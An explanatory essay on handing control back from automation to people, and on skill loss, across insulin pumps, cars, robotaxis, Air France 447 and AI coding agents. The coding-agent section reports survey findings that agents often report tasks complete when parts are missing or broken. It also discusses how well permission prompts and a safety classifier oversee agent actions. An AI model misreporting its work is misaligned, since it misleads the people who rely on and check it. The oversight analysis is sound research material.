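Automation also changes which settings get attention. *Clinical Management and Pump Parameter Adjustment of the Control-IQ Closed-Loop Control System* (O'Malley, Messer and colleagues, 2021) examined 607 occasions when someone adjusted the pump settings in the six-month Control-IQ trial that preceded the withdrawal trial. There were 3.4 adjustments per person with automation and 4.1 without it.

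Multiplying these totals by the share that involved each setting gives about 2.3 changes to basal rates for people with automation and 3.3 for people without it. Changes to carbohydrate ratios, which determine meal doses, were about as common in both groups (2.3 with automation and 2.1 without). All of the reduction was therefore in other settings, chiefly the basal rates that the pump falls back on when automation stops.

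This was reasonable while the algorithm was running. In the automated group, time in range was 71.2% in the week before an adjustment and 71.3% in the week after. Changes to meal settings did appear to help, since time above 180 mg/dL after meals fell from 43.1% to 36.0% after a ratio became stronger. The trial included scheduled reviews of settings at the start and after two and 13 weeks, so these figures reflect clinical attention more than users' own ability. They still suggest how a basal rate could become outdated without anyone being careless.

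A user who switches to injections needs a daily dose of long-acting insulin. The total basal insulin in the pump's log may not be the right dose, because in automated mode it can include insulin the algorithm gave for food.

Suppose a teenager has the British group's final averages, 39 units a day from the algorithm and 22 from meal doses, and 12 of the 39 units cover missed or undersized meal doses. If the teenager instead injects 39 units of long-acting insulin a day, the background supply is too high by 0.5 units an hour, or 4 units over an eight-hour night. If one unit lowers this teenager's glucose by 30 mg/dL, the extra insulin would lower it by about 120 mg/dL, enough to cause a severe low from a normal bedtime reading. Someone can avoid this error by agreeing on a dose with the clinic in advance, but nobody would learn to avoid it from years of successful automation.

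### Trust, reliance and overriding the device

Unlike pump logs, interviews can show how people think about relying on a device, but they can't measure ability and their samples are small. In *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, 24 adults, adolescents and parents described a hybrid system as a safety net that made up for forgotten meal doses and unplanned activity. Once they trusted it, most wanted to work with it, for example by entering a change in routine. Members of what appears to be the same group later said they had lost skills and struggled when they had to return the devices. This suggests that people can stay interested in their treatment and still get out of practice.

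Adolescents who had used a closed loop since around diagnosis gave similar accounts. Rankin, Kimbell and colleagues (2021), in *Adolescents’ and their parents’ experiences of using a closed-loop system*, interviewed 18 of these adolescents, who had used the system for at least a year, and 21 parents. The families reported little conflict, more freedom over food and few disruptions to ordinary life. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for these adolescents, because some may never have become fluent in manual treatment.

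Experienced users also asked for help. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025), in *What training and support do people need*, interviewed 22 Scottish adults who had used Control-IQ for six to 12 months. They had lived with diabetes for 30 years on average, and all had used a pump before. They still wanted staff to help them review their data and adjust settings, and some needed support to take a more passive role and drop old habits. One participant admitted to being "not very good at looking through all the data". Without an earlier interview, we can't tell whether that person had ever been better at it.

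In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, a physician interviewed in England feared that users would lose familiarity with the basic skills they would need if the technology failed and they had to go back to injections. The physician was predicting this, not describing patients who had failed to cope.

Some people have the opposite difficulty and cannot leave the device alone. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), a review, describes a trial period of several weeks in which new users watch the system closely and sometimes do extra finger-prick tests. People who managed their glucose well before automation can find it especially hard to give up control. Others become so reliant on the system that they forget key tasks or feel anxious about having to manage alone again.

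The review also reports that users trick the algorithm, for example by entering carbohydrate they have not eaten to get more insulin. Many are reluctant to tell their clinicians, so nobody knows how common this is. For someone who takes 1 unit per 10 g, a false entry of 20 g would produce 2 units of insulin. The algorithm can offset some of that by cutting the basal supply, but if automation stops soon after, the basal supply returns and nothing offsets the extra dose. False entries also distort the dosing records because they look just like meals.

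Surveys provide little numerical data on this. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* reported median scores for confidence in handling low glucose of 27.5 during automation (16 people) and 29.0 during usual care (13 people). The difference was not significant, but with so few responses the study could have missed a considerable change. Confidence while using a working device also doesn't show how confident people would be without it.

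Frequent alarms add to the burden, and the Perth families complained of disrupted sleep. The alarms may also weaken the skill of spotting a failure, because a person who has silenced many harmless ones has less reason to suspect a blocked cannula when the next one sounds.

### What guidance asks of users and clinics

The consensus report by Sherr and colleagues acknowledges the concern that people may become less skilled at dosing as they rely on the technology. It is expert opinion, so its recommendations don't bind clinics. They concentrate on preparation:

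- **Backup supplies:** besides the means to go back to injections, users should have spare batteries and charging cables, glucagon (a drug that raises glucose) and a spare sensor.
- **Ketone checks:** users may need to test for ketones when glucose is high.
- **Manual settings:** clinics should update the preset rates and dosing factors from time to time, particularly for children.
- **Protection after an exit:** users should know whether their pump still pauses insulin for lows in manual mode, and may need to change their low-glucose alerts if it does not.

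Sherr and colleagues also call for fresh training before adolescents move to adult clinics, when parents may stop sharing the work. They point out that user guides run to hundreds of pages and that few patients or clinicians are likely to read them.

Four years later, the same working group (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026) argued in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* that automation reduces how much a user needs to understand only if the technology always works. They warn, for example, that a technical fault could lead to further harm if the user doesn't know about ketone testing. They also accept that rough carbohydrate estimates can give adequate control. Both positions are sensible, but together they mean that a user can do well for years with less practice at counting and still need that skill when the pump fails.

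It is easier to check that someone has a spare pen than that they know how to use it. The Italian clinic teaches carbohydrate counting before anyone starts on automation, tests whether patients and families have learned it, and recommends periodic retraining. It also advises clinicians to ask whether the meal settings are still right or "it is the algorithm that does the job". *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) recommends reassessing at every contact whether a hospital patient can manage the device. A patient who is ill can lose that ability within hours, so the check is more urgent on a ward than at home, but it would also be useful at an annual review.

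### The missing before-and-after test

Nobody appears to have published a test of users' manual skills before and after a period on automation, though tools for part of such a test already exist. Laesser and colleagues report their picture quiz only at the start of the trial. A second quiz at the three-month crossover would have compared 21 people who had just spent three months choosing icons with 22 who had spent them counting grams. If scores before and after correlated at about 0.7, groups of that size could have detected a difference of roughly 5 g in the average error. *Protocol for a prospective, multicenter, parallel-group, open-label randomized controlled trial* (2024) describes a trial in children and young people with high-risk glucose levels, where participants' scores on a carbohydrate-counting assessment decide whether they enter grams or fixed meal sizes. Repeating that assessment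 at the end would take little extra work.

A comparison group would be essential because carbohydrate counting may get worse even without automation. In *Carbohydrate counting knowledge and its association with diabetes distress*, a study from the United Arab Emirates, people who had had diabetes longer scored lower on carbohydrate counting knowledge. They may have forgotten what they learned or been taught less in the first place.

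Picture quizzes would still miss the skills that matter most in an emergency. A test of those skills could present a scenario, such as glucose at 300 mg/dL and rising with the pump at maximum delivery, and time how long people take to check ketones, inject with a pen and replace the infusion set. They could then work out a first day of injections from their own pump data. Clinics could run the exercise before a patient starts automation and again a year later, and a trial could offer half the patients a refresher to see whether it helps.

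## Safety of handing back control in cars, aircraft and AI agents

A pump user in an emergency drill could take several minutes to test for ketones and replace an infusion set. A driver who has to take the wheel back from an automated car may have a few seconds. Skill alone therefore does not decide how a handback ends, and a comparison between fields needs at least five measures:

- the time a person has before harm begins
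- the warning, including whether it explains what has gone wrong
- the fallback state
- the receiver's readiness, meaning how alert and practised that person is at that moment
- whether many handbacks arrive at once and compete for the same people

| Handback | Time to act | Warning | Fallback state | Receiver's readiness | Many at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump leaves automated mode | Tens of minutes to hours | Alarm, sometimes delayed, which a sleeper may miss | Preset insulin rate, or no insulin if the pump itself fails | Knows the condition well, may be asleep, rarely practises injections | Rare, apart from product faults |
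| Car asks its driver to take over | Seconds | Sound, vibration or light | In some cars, a controlled stop | In the driving seat, perhaps looking at a phone | Rare |
| Robotaxi asks remote staff for help | Minutes, while traffic builds up behind it | Request to a remote team | Car waits or stops | On duty, but not at the scene | Yes, in a citywide event |
| Autopilot disconnects in cruise | Seconds to respond, minutes to recover | Alarm, often with several others | Aircraft keeps flying, with fewer protections | Trained crew with little practice at hand-flying at altitude | Rare between aircraft |
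| Coding agent stops and asks | Usually unlimited | Message on a screen | Agent waits | Often busy with other work | Common for anyone running several agents |

### Drivers taking back the wheel

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or uses a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway. An obstacle appears, a tone sounds, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 takeover studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in that time. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet. They were faster when the warning was a sound or a vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

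Drivers who take back control quickly don't necessarily drive well. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice to take over. Drivers with five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues in Leeds reported in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation disengaged. So a driver can have both hands on the wheel within three seconds and still be wandering in the lane half a minute later. Responding to a pump alarm is a similarly weak measure of readiness, since a tap on "OK" shows little more than that someone is awake.

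These experiments probably overestimate how well drivers take back control. Volunteers know that something is going to happen, and some go through several takeovers in an hour. The owner of a reliable car might go months between urgent ones.

How safely a driver can take back control depends largely on what the driver is supposed to be doing beforehand. In partially automated cars, the driver has to watch the road throughout and may get no warning at all. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting findings on whether such systems change drivers' mental workload and how much they draw drivers' eyes off the road. Researchers have therefore not settled whether designers can assume that the driver is paying attention.

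Other cars let the driver look away, so they need their own fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver about ten seconds to respond to an ordinary request to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Stopping is safer for the people in the car than driving on blind, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to other traffic. An insulin pump that returns to its preset rate creates no comparable danger for other people.

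### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so they hand decisions back to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

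A queue like this can grow very quickly once requests outnumber answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get eight. A blackout raises that to 25:

25 − 20 = 5 more cars waiting every minute

5 × 30 minutes = 150 cars waiting after half an hour

150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes' wait for the last car in the queue

The system still fails even though every answer is as good and as quick as it was the day before. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this failure.

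Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

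Two further problems would make a larger emergency worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection cannot get an answer from remote staff, however many are on duty. Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff handle each car separately.

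Waymo attributed the confirmation checks to caution in its early deployment and said that it was refining them to match its current scale. It is also giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The maker of the 780G pump made a similar change when it removed the high-glucose exit. In both cases, a handback that looked like a safety feature in a small early system became a burden in a larger one. However, a car that asks less often will sometimes proceed when a person would have stopped it. Waymo's statement doesn't include the number of requests or how many staff answered with a "no", so outsiders can't judge how much protection the checks provided.

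Pump users seldom face a queue of this kind, because each handles their own device and one person's sensor failure does not affect anyone else's. Product faults are the exception, as in the Omnipod recall of March 2026, when users who ran out of good pods had to turn to their clinics, which have queues.

### Air France 447

The best-known handback in aviation began with a failed sensor, as many exits from automated insulin delivery do. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the airspeed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Just over four minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

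France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected, and the crew could have kept it flying normally by holding a steady nose angle and a suitable thrust setting. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. Neither co-pilot identified the stall, nor did the captain, who had been resting and returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection.

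The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, so the event resembles a brief sensor dropout on a pump, where the data soon return and the danger lies in what happens in the meantime. But when the airspeed data failed, the flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and they stayed in it. The crew therefore lost the automation and a safeguard together, much as a 670G user could lose predictive low-glucose suspend on returning to manual mode.

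The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned. This was worse than giving no information, because it made the correct action seem wrong. A low-glucose alarm on an insulin pump falls silent for a similar reason when its sensor fails.

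Pump users also have an easier independent check than the pilots had. A pump user with a failed sensor can measure blood glucose with a finger prick in under a minute. The crew had no direct display of the angle at which the wing met the air, which determines whether the wing stalls. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring such a display. The pilots could have worked out what was happening from the altitude, nose angle and thrust they were shown, but they had to do it at night, in turbulence, with alarms sounding. Neither co-pilot had training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

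One crash is little evidence of how often such handbacks go wrong. The BEA also examined earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed in cruise, and those crews kept control. The loss of readings was survivable in most cases but deadly in combination with other conditions. The Cambridge overnight trial had a similar pattern, with two severe lows among 112 interruptions.

### Coding agents that stop and ask

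A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. It hands control back to the user when it stops to ask a question or request permission for an action, or when the user interrupts it. At the end of every turn, it returns its work to the user, who has to judge whether it is right.

The largest published dataset comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets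 this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. It acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to ask for passwords or access (12%) and to confirm an action before taking it (11%). Claude assigned these categories itself from its reading of the sessions.

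Independent data show far fewer questions than Anthropic's data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 4.5%. The difference may come from who uses the tool and from what counts as a question, since Anthropic's list of stops includes much more than requests for clarification. The ratio of questions to interruptions is therefore a poor basis for judging how well agents recognise their own uncertainty.

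Both figures miss the most common handback. In the same data, users responded to a finished turn with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure about 46% of the time. For a developer who gives 50 instructions in a day, the SWE-chat rates imply:

- 1.5 questions from the agent
- 2 interruptions by the developer
- 23 occasions when the developer has to send the work back

Nothing warns the developer about those 23. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 41% often had an agent report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Similarly, when a cannula is blocked, the insulin delivery system reports normal operation, and the person has to discover that they need to take over.

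Some of the work that AI agents finish may not be checked by a person. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by an AI agent. In 58% of them, no person intervened. The figure alone doesn't show whether this was because the work was good or because nobody looked closely.

### What a permission prompt is worth

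A permission prompt hands a single decision back to a person, and there is little evidence that people use these prompts well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier, which checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

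The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may do better on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because fewer prompts make its product more useful. But these objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. The survey by Wu and colleagues also supports the result, as 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers on safety-critical systems reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types.

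Claude Code now runs with the classifier by default on individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to manual approvals. This is the closest published equivalent to an insulin pump's exit rule, and it has the same flaw as the 670G's. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent is attempting something risky or has misunderstood its task, yet the software then switches from a classifier that caught 89% of dangerous commands to manual approval, which caught 13.6% in testing. Users may do better than the testers, because they have had fewer prompts to wear them down and the blocks are a sign of trouble. Anthropic has not published data on how well people perform after the switch.

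People pay attention when a handback gives them enough information to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan explains what the agent intends to do and why, while a permission prompt may show only a line of code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Users are therefore better placed to judge a plan than a particular command, which may involve details they have not been following.

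The person taking back control can also have too many agents to follow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep five agents busy, because they finish with the fifth just as the first needs attention again. With six agents, at least one is always waiting.

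An AI agent can usually wait for a person without causing harm, unlike a robotaxi waiting in a junction. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for people than working, but that nobody has shown that keeping them busy matters to the business. The queue becomes dangerous if people respond to it by approving requests faster.

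### Better routine performance, worse failures

Human-factors researchers have studied this trade-off for decades. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The degree was higher the more of the work the machine did, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, which could range from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to +1 (more automation always goes with better performance).

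The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers found that the harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them.

The second result has less evidence behind it than the first, because only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Performance was worse with more automation in five of them, no different in two, and slightly better in the other two. The tasks were also simpler than flying an airliner. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that results like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

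Insulin data fit the first half of the pattern well, since time in range rises while automation runs. The second half is harder to judge without data on the hours after an exit. The American withdrawal trial gave no clear sign that people ended up worse off than before automation, but its participants knew the change was coming, while the laboratory experiments measured what people did when the automation suddenly failed.

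The German-led registry study is closer to the laboratory comparison. Its open-loop and closed-loop users were on opposite sides of the boundary identified in the meta-analysis, because only the closed-loop users had an algorithm choosing their doses. The closed-loop users' higher rate of ketoacidosis fits the prediction, but their lower rate of hypoglycaemic coma does not. The simplest explanation is that the algorithm can withhold insulin as glucose falls but cannot replace a failed cannula. If so, more automation reduces the failures that the algorithm can act on but worsens the others.

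Experimenters in a laboratory can raise the degree of automation and keep everything else the same, but a new product can change several things at once. The 780G automates more than the 670G and also exits automated mode far less often, so users could be better off overall even if each failure were somewhat worse.

For average glucose, failures barely affect the sum. Suppose automation runs 95% of the time and adds ten points to a time in range of 60%. Suppose also, absurdly, that glucose is out of range for every minute of the other 5%:

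0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 0% = 66.5%

Users still do better with automation than without it. Only rare emergencies could reverse that conclusion, so average glucose is the wrong measure of the harm from handbacks. Similarly, average journey quality would be the wrong measure of safety for a self-driving car that drives smoothly for 999 days and crashes on the thousandth.

### Which insulin lessons carry over

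The most useful lesson from insulin delivery is that a system should keep doing something tolerable while it waits for a person to take over. Pumps do this by delivering insulin at a fixed rate, which works because insulin needs change slowly, so a rate that was about right an hour ago is seldom badly wrong now. Fixed settings also remain safe for a while in an airliner in cruise, which is why steady pitch and thrust would have saved Air France 447. But holding a car's steering wheel still for three seconds can put it off the road at the next bend, so its fallback has to be an active manoeuvre that still works when other parts have failed.

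A fallback also needs testing at the scale it will operate at, because stopping at a junction is only an inconvenience when one robotaxi does it but can block a fire engine when a hundred do. Insulin delivery data offer little guidance on this, because exits from automation rarely affect anyone except users and their caregivers.

The finding that frequent interruptions drive people away transfers well, at least to software. Many 670G users gave up automated mode because of its calibrations and exits, which left them with more manual work. Developers who tire of prompts can instead keep the automation and remove the human check, which reduces oversight. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A designer who adds prompts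 for safety may therefore get fewer checks overall. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

In every field discussed here, automation causes problems by handing back control when conditions are difficult. The 670G left automated mode during prolonged high glucose, Waymo's cars needed help when the whole city was in trouble, and the A330's autopilot disconnected when the crew had the least reliable information. Designers can't always avoid this, since automation often stops because conditions have exceeded what it can handle. They can sometimes arrange an earlier handover, as Tandem did when it asked users to switch off a faulty algorithm. Koopman's advice to suspend the robotaxi service at the first sign of trouble follows the same logic, as does having an agent present its plan before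 it starts work.

Pump users have far more time to take over than drivers do. Even if glucose is falling quickly, at 2 mg/dL a minute, it takes half an hour to go from 130 to 70, which is 600 times as long as the three seconds of an average driver takeover. An alarm that wakes a pump user after ten minutes can still prevent most harm, and a phone call to a clinic can be part of the plan. In a car, any measure that requires a person to wake up, read a message or consult someone is too slow for an urgent event. Evidence that people can manage hundreds of exits from automated insulin delivery without an emergency therefore doesn't show that drivers could safely take back control.

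Coding agents are at the other extreme, because most of their handbacks have no deadline. The exceptions are actions that nobody can undo, which Anthropic estimated made up 0.8% of its agents' actions through its public interface. For those, the person has to be ready to step in before the agent proceeds.

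## Human skill after automation in medicine, flying and programming

A handback with no deadline still goes wrong if the person can no longer do the task. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people are likely to lose that ability. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rare, difficult cases to the operator, who no longer does the easy daily work that kept the skill in use. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job calls for more skill than ordinary manual control did.

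If Bainbridge is right, people who have worked with automation for a while should do the task worse by hand than they did before, or worse than similar people who kept working by hand. The loss should be larger when the automation seldom needs help. It should also be larger in newcomers, because Bainbridge suspected that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual control, which later operators would never acquire.

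Any such test has to be done with the automation off, because results with it on can mislead. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did alone soon afterwards. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people played a game scored in discs, first with an AI assistant and then without it. Those who did best with help tended to do worse alone (a rank correlation of −0.31). The assisted players also rated their unaided success more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. Most insulin data have the same weakness as evidence of skill, because they describe people whose automation was running.

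### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the on-screen steering guide off. Flying this way, they missed 15% of their speed targets on arrival, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

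The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks of manual flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, only one avoided a significant error, and seven were wrong about where to abandon the landing. The researchers also disabled the automatic failure warnings and made every airspeed reading wrong, as on Air France 447. All but one pilot slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

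The insulin tasks divide in a similar way. Pump users replace an infusion set every few days, so that skill should last. Working out why glucose is 300 mg/dL and rising is more like the pilots' airspeed problem, and users practice it far less.

The study did not test the same pilots earlier or include a comparison group that had flown without automation. Unreliable airspeed confuses pilots of any background, so some errors may have occurred because the test was hard. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off the stall warning more often. This fits the idea that passive supervision erodes skill, but inattentive pilots may also have been weaker to begin with. A larger simulator study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann in 2016 found that recent practice predicted the precision of manual flying better than total experience did.

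### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence in medicine on human skill after automation comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

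*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software ran only on some days, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced (795 patients) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 patients), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had been qualified for 28 years on average. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

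The most serious objection is that the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres gave the free slots to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their limitations. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but more than a third of cases had no recorded reason for the examination. A lesser concern is that doctors may have been more rushed, though they were also doing fewer screening examinations.

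The study also lacks withdrawal times, which record how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, adds that the secondary measures did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if skill had really declined. This argument is only partly convincing, because the number of adenomas found per examination fell by 20%, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop was just short of statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, which is more reassuring.

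Several doctors, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), wrote to the journal about the Polish study. In a published reply, three of the study's investigators described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group differed significantly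 from its starting level.

The trial could still have missed a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the rate would have fallen to:

- Odds at the start: 0.283 ÷ 0.717 ≈ 0.395
- Odds at the lower limit: 0.395 × 0.76 ≈ 0.300
- Detection rate: 0.300 ÷ 1.300 ≈ 23%

That would be a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Doctors at that stage normally improve, so a flat result could hide some lost learning.

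A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, also found that doctors' detection rates without AI held steady. One hospital put the detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and 53 doctors used both kinds of room. Doctors who started with high rates kept improving. Critics pointed out that more patients in the rooms without AI had invasive cancers (1.8% compared with 0.7%). In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers put this down mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If so, the rooms without AI may have received patients with more lesions to find, which could hide a decline in skill.

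### Learning a task with AI help

The doctors and pilots were experts before automation arrived. Beginners may never acquire the skill, and the evidence for this is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets automated help.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts involved, including how to read and debug the code. The AI group scored around 50% and the others around 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The paper reports a gap of 17%. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, which was not a significant difference.

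How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Average scores were 24% to 39% in the three lowest-scoring patterns of use, which included handing over the whole task, and 65% to 86% in the three highest, where participants asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions. The groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so keener learners may simply have asked better questions.

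In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke objects to reading the study as proof that AI makes people slower and less able, and he is right that it proves less than that. Participants had at most 35 minutes, were told to work as fast as they could, and took the quiz straight afterwards. The study did not measure what they remembered a month later, or whether a programmer who finishes more tasks with AI eventually catches up.

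Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something closer to a forced exit. They gave people fraction problems with an AI assistant, took the assistant away without warning, and gave them three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group 74%. That comparison was flawed because a screening rule removed weak participants from the control group, while weak participants in the AI group could use the AI to pass it. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, screened everyone before the help began. The AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

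The control group had just done 15 minutes of practice that the AI group had missed, so the result may show a lack of warm-up more than a loss of ability. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so people had little reason to persist. The drop was largest among the 61% who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that withhold direct answers can prevent later losses, but that earlier work had not shown that they work better than practice without AI.

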